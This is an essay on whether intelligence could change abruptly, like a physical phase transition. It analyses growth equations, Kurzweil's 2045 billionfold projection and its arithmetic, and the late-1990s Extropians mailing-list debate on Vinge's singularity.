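# Phase transitions in intelligence: Kurzweil's projections, the mailing-list debate and the evidence for sharp gains beyond human level

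## What a phase transition in intelligence would mean

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour that occurs when a smoothly varying quantity passes a critical value, as when heated water boils. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply the term to minds. They suggest that as brains grow, or as computers gain speed and training, intelligence might change suddenly rather than gradually, and they usually place this change at or somewhat above the human level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil projects that machine computation will multiply human intelligence about a billionfold by 2045. From the late 1990s, enthusiasts debated artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks) on mailing lists. Some participants, including Hal Finney, compared passing the human level to a phase transition, while others doubted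 that any such threshold exists.

Nobody has described a phase transition in intelligence as exactly as physicists can describe water boiling, so people who agree that one is coming may expect quite different things.

### Boiling water

When water is heated at ordinary pressure, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied. Density can serve as the order parameter, the quantity whose behaviour changes at the transition. Between 20°C and 99°C the density hardly changes, but at 100°C the liquid turns to vapour and the density falls by a factor of more than 1,000 (Vojta, 2013, *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems*). The temperature stays constant while the water boils, because all the incoming heat goes into turning liquid into vapour, and the two phases coexist. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

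Physicists call a transition continuous when it has no jump. Hot iron becomes magnetic as it cools through its critical temperature, but its magnetisation grows from zero. In the simplest theory, Lev Landau's, the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature, so the iron is twice as magnetic at four degrees below as at one degree below. The curve of magnetisation against temperature has a sharp corner at the critical temperature but no gap.

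Water can turn into steam without boiling. As the pressure rises, the boiling point rises and liquid and vapour grow more alike, until they become indistinguishable at the critical point, 374°C and 217 atmospheres. At higher pressures water has only one fluid phase. If cold water is compressed beyond 217 atmospheres and heated well past 374°C, and the pressure is then lowered, it changes continuously into ordinary steam. That steam differs from the water exactly as much as steam from a kettle does. So we can't infer a jump between two states, whether of water or of minds, from how much they differ.

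Leo Kadanoff points out in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) that a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinite system. In a finite magnet, the jump is actually a steep slope, which gets steeper the more atoms the magnet has. Brains and computers are finite too, so they could show only a steep change, and steepness is a matter of degree. Whether a jump appears also depends on what is held constant. *Discontinuous Percolation Transitions in Epidemic Processes, Surface Depinning in Random Media* (2012) gives the example of water heated in a rigid sealed vessel, which keeps the volume fixed. As the temperature rises, a growing share of the water turns to vapour, without any jump.

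### Three claims under one name

Applied to minds, "phase transition" can mean a jump in level, a change of growth regime or a difference in kind. (There are looser uses too. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, means by it that whichever kind of advanced intelligence comes first locks in everything after it, which is a claim about irreversibility.)

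A jump in level is a large rise in capability for a small rise in the control parameter, such as brain size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). This kind of transition is the most similar to boiling. It need not involve time, since researchers can look for it by comparing what systems of different sizes can do. The evidence supports a jump if capability stays nearly flat over a wide range of sizes and then makes most of its rise within a narrow one, and if the rise stays steep when researchers build more systems within that narrow range. Finding that those extra systems have middling abilities would weaken the case.

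A change of growth regime is a lasting change in how fast capability grows. Suppose capability has doubled every ten years for a century and then begins to double every year. Its level doesn't jump on the day of the change, but a decade later it is about a thousand times higher. A doubling time that falls and stays down is evidence of a regime change. The evidence against one is a single growth rate that fits the record before and after the supposed change, or a burst of progress after which the old rate returns, though such a burst might well be a jump in level.

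The claim of a difference in kind is that minds past some point can do or understand things that no lesser mind could, given any amount of time. Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the standard illustration in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he asked whether a dog's mind, enormously sped up, would produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. If a lesser mind did manage such a thing when given more time and a notebook, that would be evidence against a difference in kind. Evidence in favour is much harder to get, because a mind that fails after a thousand years might still succeed after two thousand. The best evidence that observation can offer is a task on which extra time brings the lesser mind no improvement at all, and concluding that it could never do the task would still require an argument about what that mind lacks.

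None of the three claims implies another. A new design might suddenly raise every score without changing the pace of later progress. Growth might speed up a hundredfold through a long series of small steps. And a mind might differ in kind from ours even if evolution or engineering reached it without a jump, just as water can become steam without an abrupt change if its temperature and pressure are taken around the critical point.

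### The growth equation

Arguments about growth regimes usually start from one equation:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the system's capability, dI/dt is the speed at which capability rises, k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement. When I doubles, dI/dt is multiplied by 1.4 if p = 0.5, by 2 if p = 1, and by 2.8 if p = 1.5.

Let I = 1 at the start and k = 0.5 a year, so that every case begins growing at the same rate. With p = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)², which grows faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential and reaches 4 after four years. With p = 1, it is the ordinary exponential e^(t/2), which reaches 7.4 after four years. With p = 1.5, it is I = (4/(4 − t))². The denominator reaches zero at t = 4, so capability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The roboticist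 Hans Moravec (2003) solved the same family of equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and recorded his surprise that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Any constant exponent above 1 produces one, though it arrives later the closer p is to 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out what happens when the speed of improvement is proportional to I·log(I). The result is a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but, unlike a singularity, stays finite at every date. Ord's formula gives no growth at I = 1, where the logarithm is zero, so the comparison below uses k·I·(1 + ln I), which starts at the same speed as the others.

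| Growth law | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Double exponential | 1.9 | 5.6 | 33 | 595 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

The two bottom rows suggest that a singularity would be hard to see coming. The double exponential is well ahead through year three, and the curve heading to infinity overtakes it only about three months before the end. An observer in year three who had to guess which curve would reach infinity would probably choose the wrong one. Ord argues more generally that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole course of the feedback, so no finite run of measurements can confirm or exclude it unless one already knows the form of the equation.

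Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models does. One reason he gives for doubting it is that improvement comes in rounds that each take time, which the smooth equation leaves out. He cites a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff from 1985, in which digital researchers double the speed of computers and thereby their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and by the end of the fourth year there have been infinitely many doublings. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports the same result for equations fitted to the long-run history of life and society, whose step-by-step versions have no singularity.

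An intelligence explosion is still a large claim without infinite growth. Ord sketches one that begins with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off at some ceiling. This would be a full change of growth regime, even though growth would never jump or become infinite.

With p constant, the equation is smooth throughout and has no change of regime at the human level. Such a change requires k or p to change there, for instance because machines replace people in the research. The closest thing to a literal critical value in this mathematics is p = 1. A drift in p from 0.9 to 1.1 would look trivial in any short record, but the growth rate would go from falling as capability rises to climbing without limit.

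### The choice of scale

Density has a natural unit. Intelligence has none, and the units people choose can make a jump or take one away.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the units used to measure it. Chess ratings are an example. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, which commentators sometimes read as slow, linear progress. Measured by the odds against a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially, since every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Both descriptions are correct. Plotting the logarithm of a double exponential would likewise produce a plain exponential, so even the claim that growth is faster than exponential depends on the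 units.

A change of scale can also make steady progress look like a leap to infinity. Suppose a system makes four errors per hundred hours of work, and each year it makes one fewer, until it makes none. The average time between errors then rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and finally infinity. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, after an infinity in the early mathematics of black holes that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. He warns that a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon of the testing organisation METR, behaves somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes about half the time. A model could reach an infinite horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked abilities that the test leaves out.

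An ordinary exponential creates a similar illusion. On a chart with a linear axis, it seems to run flat and then turn sharply upward, and people mistake the bend for a turning point. According to an essay in Veneer Magazine, the bend appears near the end of the chart wherever the chart ends, so Benjamin Franklin would have placed the singularity in his own day if he had drawn the same graph in the 1700s. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

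Some changes are sharp whatever units are used. Boiling at ordinary pressure is abrupt on any scale of density, because water has no stable form with a density between those of the liquid and the vapour. The corresponding test for minds is whether systems of intermediate ability exist or can be built, which is a better test than the shape of a curve. Ord shows that a true singularity also remains one when a measure is replaced by its logarithm, since whenever one grows without bound the other does too. A difference in kind depends least on units, because whether a mind can ever solve a given problem has a yes-or-no answer. For other claims of a sharp change, it is reasonable to choose the scale before looking at the data and to distrust a jump that appears on only one scale.

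### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The three best-known accounts of a break in the history of intelligence depend on different claims. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires a change of growth regime, but not a jump in level or minds that we could never understand. Vinge, who expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, described its arrival as "a point where our models must be discarded". He too expected a runaway, but his claim that we could not predict what lay beyond that point depends on the new minds differing from ours in kind, since he considered a mind like ours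 running faster only a weak form of superhumanity. Kurzweil needs the least. In his account of accelerating change, growth speeds up along one smooth curve and the human level is just another point on it, so the regime changes only in the mild sense that the growth rate keeps gradually rising. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explained that he used "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, rather than an infinity.

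These positions are easy to confuse, but in their strong forms they conflict, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts Vinge's view that nobody of merely human intelligence can make such a forecast. It also contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress should outpace Moore's law once machines do the research.

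## Kurzweil's projection of a billionfold increase by 2045

Kurzweil bases his smooth curve on a general thesis about evolution. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. DNA gave living things a way to record the results of earlier evolutionary experiments. Much later, a species with reason and opposable thumbs began to build technology, and its engineers now use computers to design computers. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the law of accelerating returns to both. He also describes an economic feedback. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself grows.

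Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth across a succession of methods, which he calls paradigms. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy. They covered five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would have made a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. This is real evidence of acceleration in computing. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, but the belief that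 a new paradigm will always arrive in time is an extrapolation from four past successions.

Kurzweil also makes a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years produces about 15,000 years' worth in a century. The premise is weaker, because in the same essay he writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years around 2000. That is a speedup of perhaps fifty times, or fewer than six doublings in a thousand years. He allows for this by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but then the ten-year doubling describes only recent history, and he has no way to measure "progress" as he does computing power.

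### Where the billion comes from

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that machines would come to make up most of our civilisation's intelligence. His billionfold figure compares the computers he expected the world to build in a single year of the mid-2040s with the brains of everyone alive. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. That reconstruction follows, with the arithmetic filled in.

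| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|
| Calculations per second to match one brain | 10^16 |
| Number of people | 10^10 |
| All human brains together | 10^26 |
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10^26 |
| World spending on computation | $10^12 a year, or 10^9 lots of $1,000 |
| Machine capacity built each year | 10^35 |
| Machine capacity divided by human capacity | 10^9 |

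The figure for one brain comes from models of small parts of it. One team estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does would take 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum needed about 10^4 calculations per second per neuron, which makes 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16. He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality might require a detailed model of every neuron, at about 10^19. Both models cover fairly specialised functions, so extending them to the whole brain means assuming that the areas we reason with need no more calculation per neuron.

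The next two inputs are conservative. Ten billion people exceeds the world population in 2005 or now, which makes the human side of the comparison larger. Kurzweil put world spending on computation at about $10^11 a year when he wrote, expected it to reach $10^12 by 2030 and kept that figure for the mid-2040s.

The price of computation is the weak input. The book's appendix contains a formula that Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century machines. According to that formula, $1,000 buys only 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second in 2045, which makes the ratio for that year about 24 million, not a billion. It buys 10^26 around 2049, the year Kurzweil gives in the appendix. The curve is so steep by then that the discrepancy amounts to less than four years, but the book still contains both answers for 2045.

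Kurzweil has also described a billionfold increase in computation per dollar, which is easy to confuse with this projection but involves no comparison with human brains. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 he had shared with other students at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. He called this a billionfold gain and expected another within 25 years, by about 2034.

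### The mathematical supplement

Kurzweil attached a short mathematical model to the 2001 essay and revised it for the book. V stands for the computing power that a dollar buys, and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first version has two assumptions:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then brings in money. He assumes that N, the resources people devote to computation, also grows exponentially, as c₃·e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V:

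dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The solution is W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)], a double exponential. The 2001 essay incorrectly printed it in the form (a^(pt))^(qt), where a, p and q are constants. That simplifies to a^(pqt²), which grows faster than an exponential but much more slowly than a double exponential. The book gives the correct form.

The curve that he fitted to the data is a true double exponential:

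calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

The model depends on its assumptions more than the good fit suggests. Kurzweil asserts that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computation without testing this. If each advance were harder to find than the last, even the first version would grow more slowly than an exponential. The second exponential comes entirely from rising resources, so if N levelled off, growth would become an ordinary exponential. The billionfold calculation is therefore inconsistent with the reasoning in Kurzweil's own supplement, because it holds spending at $10^12 after 2030 while the price of computation keeps falling ever faster.

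Some versions of the model reach infinity in finite time. Because innovations often multiply one another's effects, Kurzweil tries dW/dt = C^W, with C a constant above 1, and finds that W becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. He also shows that dW/dt = W^a has a singularity for any a above 1. He rejects both equations because finite matter and energy can't hold infinite knowledge and because the data so far match a double exponential. The first reason is sound, though growth could still follow a singular curve until it met a physical limit. The second is weak, because the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart until close to the singularity. He settles on dW/dt = W·ln W, whose solution is a double exponential that stays finite, and justifies it by comparing knowledge to a network whose value rises with n·log(n), where n is the number of users.

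### Choosing a date on a smooth curve

None of the finite curves has a special point. The "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, moves with the scale of the chart, so it can't determine the date of the Singularity, although Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching it. The table below uses his fitted formula and spending of $10^12 a year to show when one year's new computers would match various multiples of the combined computing power of all human brains.

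| Machine capacity built in a year, relative to all human brains | Date on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |

In the main text of the book, Kurzweil put the first of these milestones in the early 2030s, when he expected $1,000 to buy between 10^17 and 10^20 calculations per second. He chose the billionfold date for the Singularity instead, because the earlier milestone would not yet profoundly expand our intelligence. AI Impacts finds this choice unexplained, and nothing in the arithmetic favours a billion over a million. A billion might do as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is unclear why machines with the capacity of the whole human race would leave the world largely as it was.

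Kurzweil responds to doubts about his estimate of the brain's computing power by saying that even large errors shift the dates by only a few years. The table supports this, on his assumptions. Replacing 10^16 with 10^19 moves every date down one row, a delay of seven or eight years. If computing power per dollar doubled only every two years, the same error would delay the dates by twenty years. AI Impacts also objects that he counts the computers built in a year when he should count all those in use. This makes little difference because his formula has output growing nearly threefold a year by 2045, so all the older machines together would add only about 60% to the newest year's production.

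In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that the apparent bend in a smooth curve moves along with the end of the chart, so an observer at any time in history could have announced that the singularity was imminent. Kurzweil agreed that the curve has the same shape everywhere but denied that this hurt his case, because by "singularity" he means an event horizon, not an infinity. In his example, when the early Internet's forerunner grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million followed an identical curve on a logarithmic chart but changed the world.

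I think the reply answers the objection that a smooth curve can't bring about a transformation. But it also means that we can't infer the transformation from the curve. Any sharp change would be in what people and machines can do with a given amount of computation, which a chart of prices doesn't show.

Kelly also questioned whether intelligence can increase itself at all. He argued that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant yet can't make a mind cleverer than its own, and that we only assume we are different. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack what technology requires, including a thumb that can manipulate objects well, and that people have already begun to model parts of their own brains. In the 2005 book he wrote that human intelligence lies just above the critical threshold for extending itself without limit. His account therefore includes something like a critical value, but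 he places it between apes and humans rather than at some level still to come.

In 2026 Kelly reposted his essay with a note saying that the techno-singularity is an ongoing illusion. A reader commented that the rules of a system can shift suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, so phase transitions don't concern rates of change. Kelly appears to have accepted this in a reply, writing that he had conflated the intelligence explosion with the phase transition it might lead to, and that a phase transition could come any day, long before the "singularity". His objection is therefore an argument against using an exponential curve to predict a date, and it leaves open whether minds might change abruptly for some other reason.

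### The milestone charts

Kurzweil relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" for his claim that acceleration runs through all of history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each major event took place, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The events run from the origin of life to the personal computer and fall close to a straight line.

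The line means that each gap is a roughly constant fraction of the time between the event and the present. Near the beginning, cells appear two billion years after the origin of life, about half the time since life began. Near the end, the World Wide Web follows the personal computer by fourteen years, again about half the time that remained. If the pattern continued exactly, infinitely many milestones would occur before the present day. The journalist Kevin Drum illustrated this by extending the chart, which stopped some decades short of the present. In his version, which Kelly reproduced, the singularity had apparently arrived.

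Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. On an axis that shows the logarithm of the years before now, the present is infinitely far to the right, whichever year we call the present. A trend can be extended only on a linear time axis. But this defence also means that the chart named "Countdown to Singularity" can't be used to predict the date of any future event. Kurzweil said its only purpose was to show acceleration.

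Even the acceleration depends on which events the chart includes. Seven of the entries are mammals, primates, the superfamily of apes and humans, the family of hominids, the genus Homo, Homo sapiens and Homo sapiens sapiens. Each group is a subset of the one before, so the dates get closer together as the list narrows towards humans. One could make a similar list for any recent species of beetle. The chart also groups the modern entries inconsistently, counting the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones but the telephone, electricity and radio as one.

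Kurzweil anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which also followed the trend. Modis had written two of the fifteen lists, but a more serious problem is that combining lists removes individual quirks without removing a bias that all the compilers share. They live in the present, so they know the last few centuries in much finer detail than the last few hundred million years. If each of them chose about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and so on back, the straight line would appear whatever had happened.

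It is clear without a chart that technology changes faster than species evolve. The series of computing machines is better evidence for Kurzweil, because he can define the growing quantity without first deciding which events were important.

### Computation and intelligence

The claim that machines will be a billion times "more powerful" than all human intelligence is about calculations per second. A high rate of calculation doesn't guarantee useful work, as Kurzweil's own example shows. He calculates that the atoms of a one-kilogram rock change state about 10^42 times a second, roughly ten trillion times the capacity of all human brains even at his highest estimate. But the rock does no useful work because its activity has no useful organisation.

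Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. His main answer is that researchers will learn the brain's methods by scanning and modelling it. In 2005 he said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that adequate software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complex, since the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes with the repetition removed. That limits the length of the instructions but not the time needed to understand them, since even a short formula can be very hard to find.

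According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil and other commentators disagree on a key point, which is how quickly this understanding will come. Sharper scans don't necessarily improve our understanding of how thought works. Kurzweil's argument shows that software will improve quickly in some sense, but it doesn't establish that the software and hardware will arrive together, because he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress.

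The most capable AI systems of the 2020s were neural networks trained on huge collections of text, and nobody built them by copying the brain region by region. Kurzweil partly anticipated this in 2001, when he described training large neural networks and having computers read all of the world's literature, although he thought reverse engineering the brain was the most compelling route. The success of those networks supports his general view that the software would follow as hardware improved, but it doesn't show how much intelligence a given increase in computation brings. His curve of computing prices is compatible with a billionfold increase in computation bringing a vast increase in ability, but also with gains that shrink with every doubling.

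### Merging with the machines

The billionfold increase described so far applies to machines. Kurzweil speaks of multiplying *human* intelligence because he expects people to absorb these machines. The 2005 book describes billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, that would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. He argues that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power each year and so would eventually do most of the thinking. In *celebrating*, an essay reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) wrote of raising the brain's hundred trillion connections a millionfold. That increase is per person and is a different quantity from the billionfold increase.

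Intelligence amplification of this kind would give the human level a significance that it lacks on the price curve. Suppose an implant starts with a thousandth of a brain's capacity and doubles every year. After five years its owner has gained about 3%. After ten years the implant equals the brain, and after twenty it is a thousand times larger. On a logarithmic axis, the person's total capacity stays almost flat for most of a decade and then bends upward into a steep straight line. The bend comes from adding a growing capacity to a fixed one, not from the choice of axis. The growth regime would change, without a jump in capacity, when the implant overtakes the brain.

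The same reasoning, applied to civilisation as a whole, suggests a date earlier than 2045. If total capacity is the sum of human brains, which stay as they are, and machines, which multiply, then the bend comes when the two are about equal. In the book, this happens in the early 2030s, the date Kurzweil considered but did not choose.

The projection assumes that brain and machine can work as one mind. Kurzweil thinks this needs more than a "thin pipe" between them, and wants connections in billions of places. The device that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first put into a person in January 2024 had 1,024 electrodes, for a brain of around 10^11 neurons. It let the recipient, who was paralysed, move a computer cursor by thought. This helped him greatly, but a healthy person can do the same with a mouse. Cochlear implants and the stimulators used for Parkinson's disease, which Kurzweil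 offers as early steps towards merger, also restore part of a lost ability. (He wrote that the Parkinson's implant replaces the neurons destroyed by the disease, but it actually sends electrical pulses to those that remain.) Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent, so the projected doubling has no starting point yet.

### The dates so far

Kurzweil has long held to his main dates. In 2005 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person, and he has a bet on it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both 2029 and 2045 and described the Singularity as the point when people augment themselves with millions of times their biological computing power. His consistency doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, and neither date has arrived.

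His intermediate forecasts for hardware are easier to check. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The book's main projection was that $1,000 would buy the same speed by 2025, or by about 2020 if engineers took certain shortcuts, such as specialised chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10^14 32-bit calculations per second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. At the lowest precision that AI programs can use, Nvidia's highest figure is equivalent to 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000. The forecast was therefore 6 to 200 times too high, depending on what counts as a calculation. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

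That is a better result than many of his critics would have expected. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) found only his appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously, and assumed a doubling time of two years. Kurzweil estimated that personal computers in 2005 performed a little over 10^9 calculations per second. At the review's rate, they would have become a thousand times faster by 2025, but the graphics card is at least 50,000 times faster. Much of the gain came from moving the work from general-purpose processors to specialised ones, and Kurzweil's theory predicts such timely changes of method.

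To reach 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2045, computation per dollar would have to double every six or seven months for the twenty years from 2025. If it doubled every two years, $1 trillion would buy between half and seventeen times the capacity of all human brains in 2045. By Kurzweil's reckoning, even this would add enormously to the world's thinking power, but it would fall short of the billionfold increase he projected by a factor of more than fifty million.

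## The debate on the Extropians, SL4 and AGI mailing lists

Kurzweil wrote for the general public, while much of the more detailed argument about whether anything sudden would happen at the human level took place on three e-mail lists with overlapping memberships.

The Extropians list was the oldest. The philosopher Max More and his associates started it in the early 1990s alongside a magazine, *Extropy*, for people who hoped technology would overcome ageing and the other limits of human nature. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and the list was "hugely active". The list's archive, *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages for August 2000, more than fifty a day. The regular writers included the programmer Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher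 Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the young Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky started SL4 in 2000 and named it after "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Some of the Extropians wrote there too. In 2004, for instance, Bostrom announced an essay on how evolution might lead to dystopia, and Wilson (2004) thanked him for it in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*. The AGI list was for people trying to design thinking machines. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, one of Goertzel's organisations, sponsored it.

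### Vinge's runaway

In 1998 Hanson tried to make the argument more orderly. He complained that many people foresaw a singularity but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so he asked everyone to discuss Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September. Hanson selected fifteen of the messages (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

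Bostrom's written comment separated three claims that Vinge had run together: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. People on the list argued mainly about the first claim. Vinge expected almost vertical progress because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that processors had become much faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

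Finney answered that there might be a threshold. Primitive simulation tools might make no noticeable difference, and the world's computers might still be too weak to matter. He suggested comparing total computing power with total brainpower. On current trends, computers would dominate within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, he thought, our civilisation's ability to solve problems might grow thousands, millions and eventually billions of times. Kurzweil's merger of brains and machines follows the same reasoning, in which a growing quantity overtakes a fixed one and the total rises more steeply.

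Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. It would make the economy double about every two years, in step with computers, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge, who had written of a transformation within a month or two. World output was then doubling roughly every twenty years, so even the growth Hanson granted would have been a large shift to a faster growth regime, though without a jump.

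Yudkowsky's model was more explosive. In it, computers as capable as people do the research, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's toy model. Written as a growth equation, this has p = 2. Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all the thinking done by humans and machines together, then hardware should have been improving much faster in 1998 than in 1930, because the human population had tripled, but the rate of improvement had not risen with population. If it depended only on the thinking that went into computer research, then doubling the number of researchers should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't believe it would.

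Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model to illustrate how positive feedback tends to drive things to extremes, not to serve as a technical argument. But positive feedback alone doesn't produce runaway growth. With p = 0.5, a more capable system improves faster than a less capable one, but growth is still slower than exponential. Hanson was in effect asking for evidence that p is greater than 1, and he didn't get any.

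Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the feedback was already at work. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and he doubted they could have built the chips of 1998 without the earlier ones. People still had to think up the ideas, but Sullivan expected machines to take over that part too. He saw no reason why the resulting growth should be explosive rather than exponential.

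In another message from that month, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky argued that the length of the improvement loop would make the difference. Improving human brains, he wrote, is a slow, two-stage cycle in which technology enhances people, who then develop better technology, and the surgical methods he had in mind would need to begin in infancy. An AI that rewrote itself would complete the cycle in a single step. He said that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could probably build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He never got such a project, so the forecast remains untested. But the upper end of his range is almost nine thousand times the lower, which suggests that he had no measured rate to work from.

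Although Vinge called it foolish to bet, he thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff (an extremely rapid one) arising from networks of many small processors. His second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. In his written replies he had imagined a rule for that case, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Every doubling of computing power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true and had no unit for "effectiveness", but if it held, Kurzweil's price curve could continue without an explosion in intelligence.

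The participants also disagreed about whether the new minds would be different in kind. Sullivan thought that companies and markets were already superintelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He thought direct links between brains might redefine what it means to be human, but expected them to make large organisations more efficient without changing how they work. An economist might then see only a modest rise in output while human beings changed beyond recognition. Individual minds would then differ in kind from ours without a major change in the pattern of economic growth.

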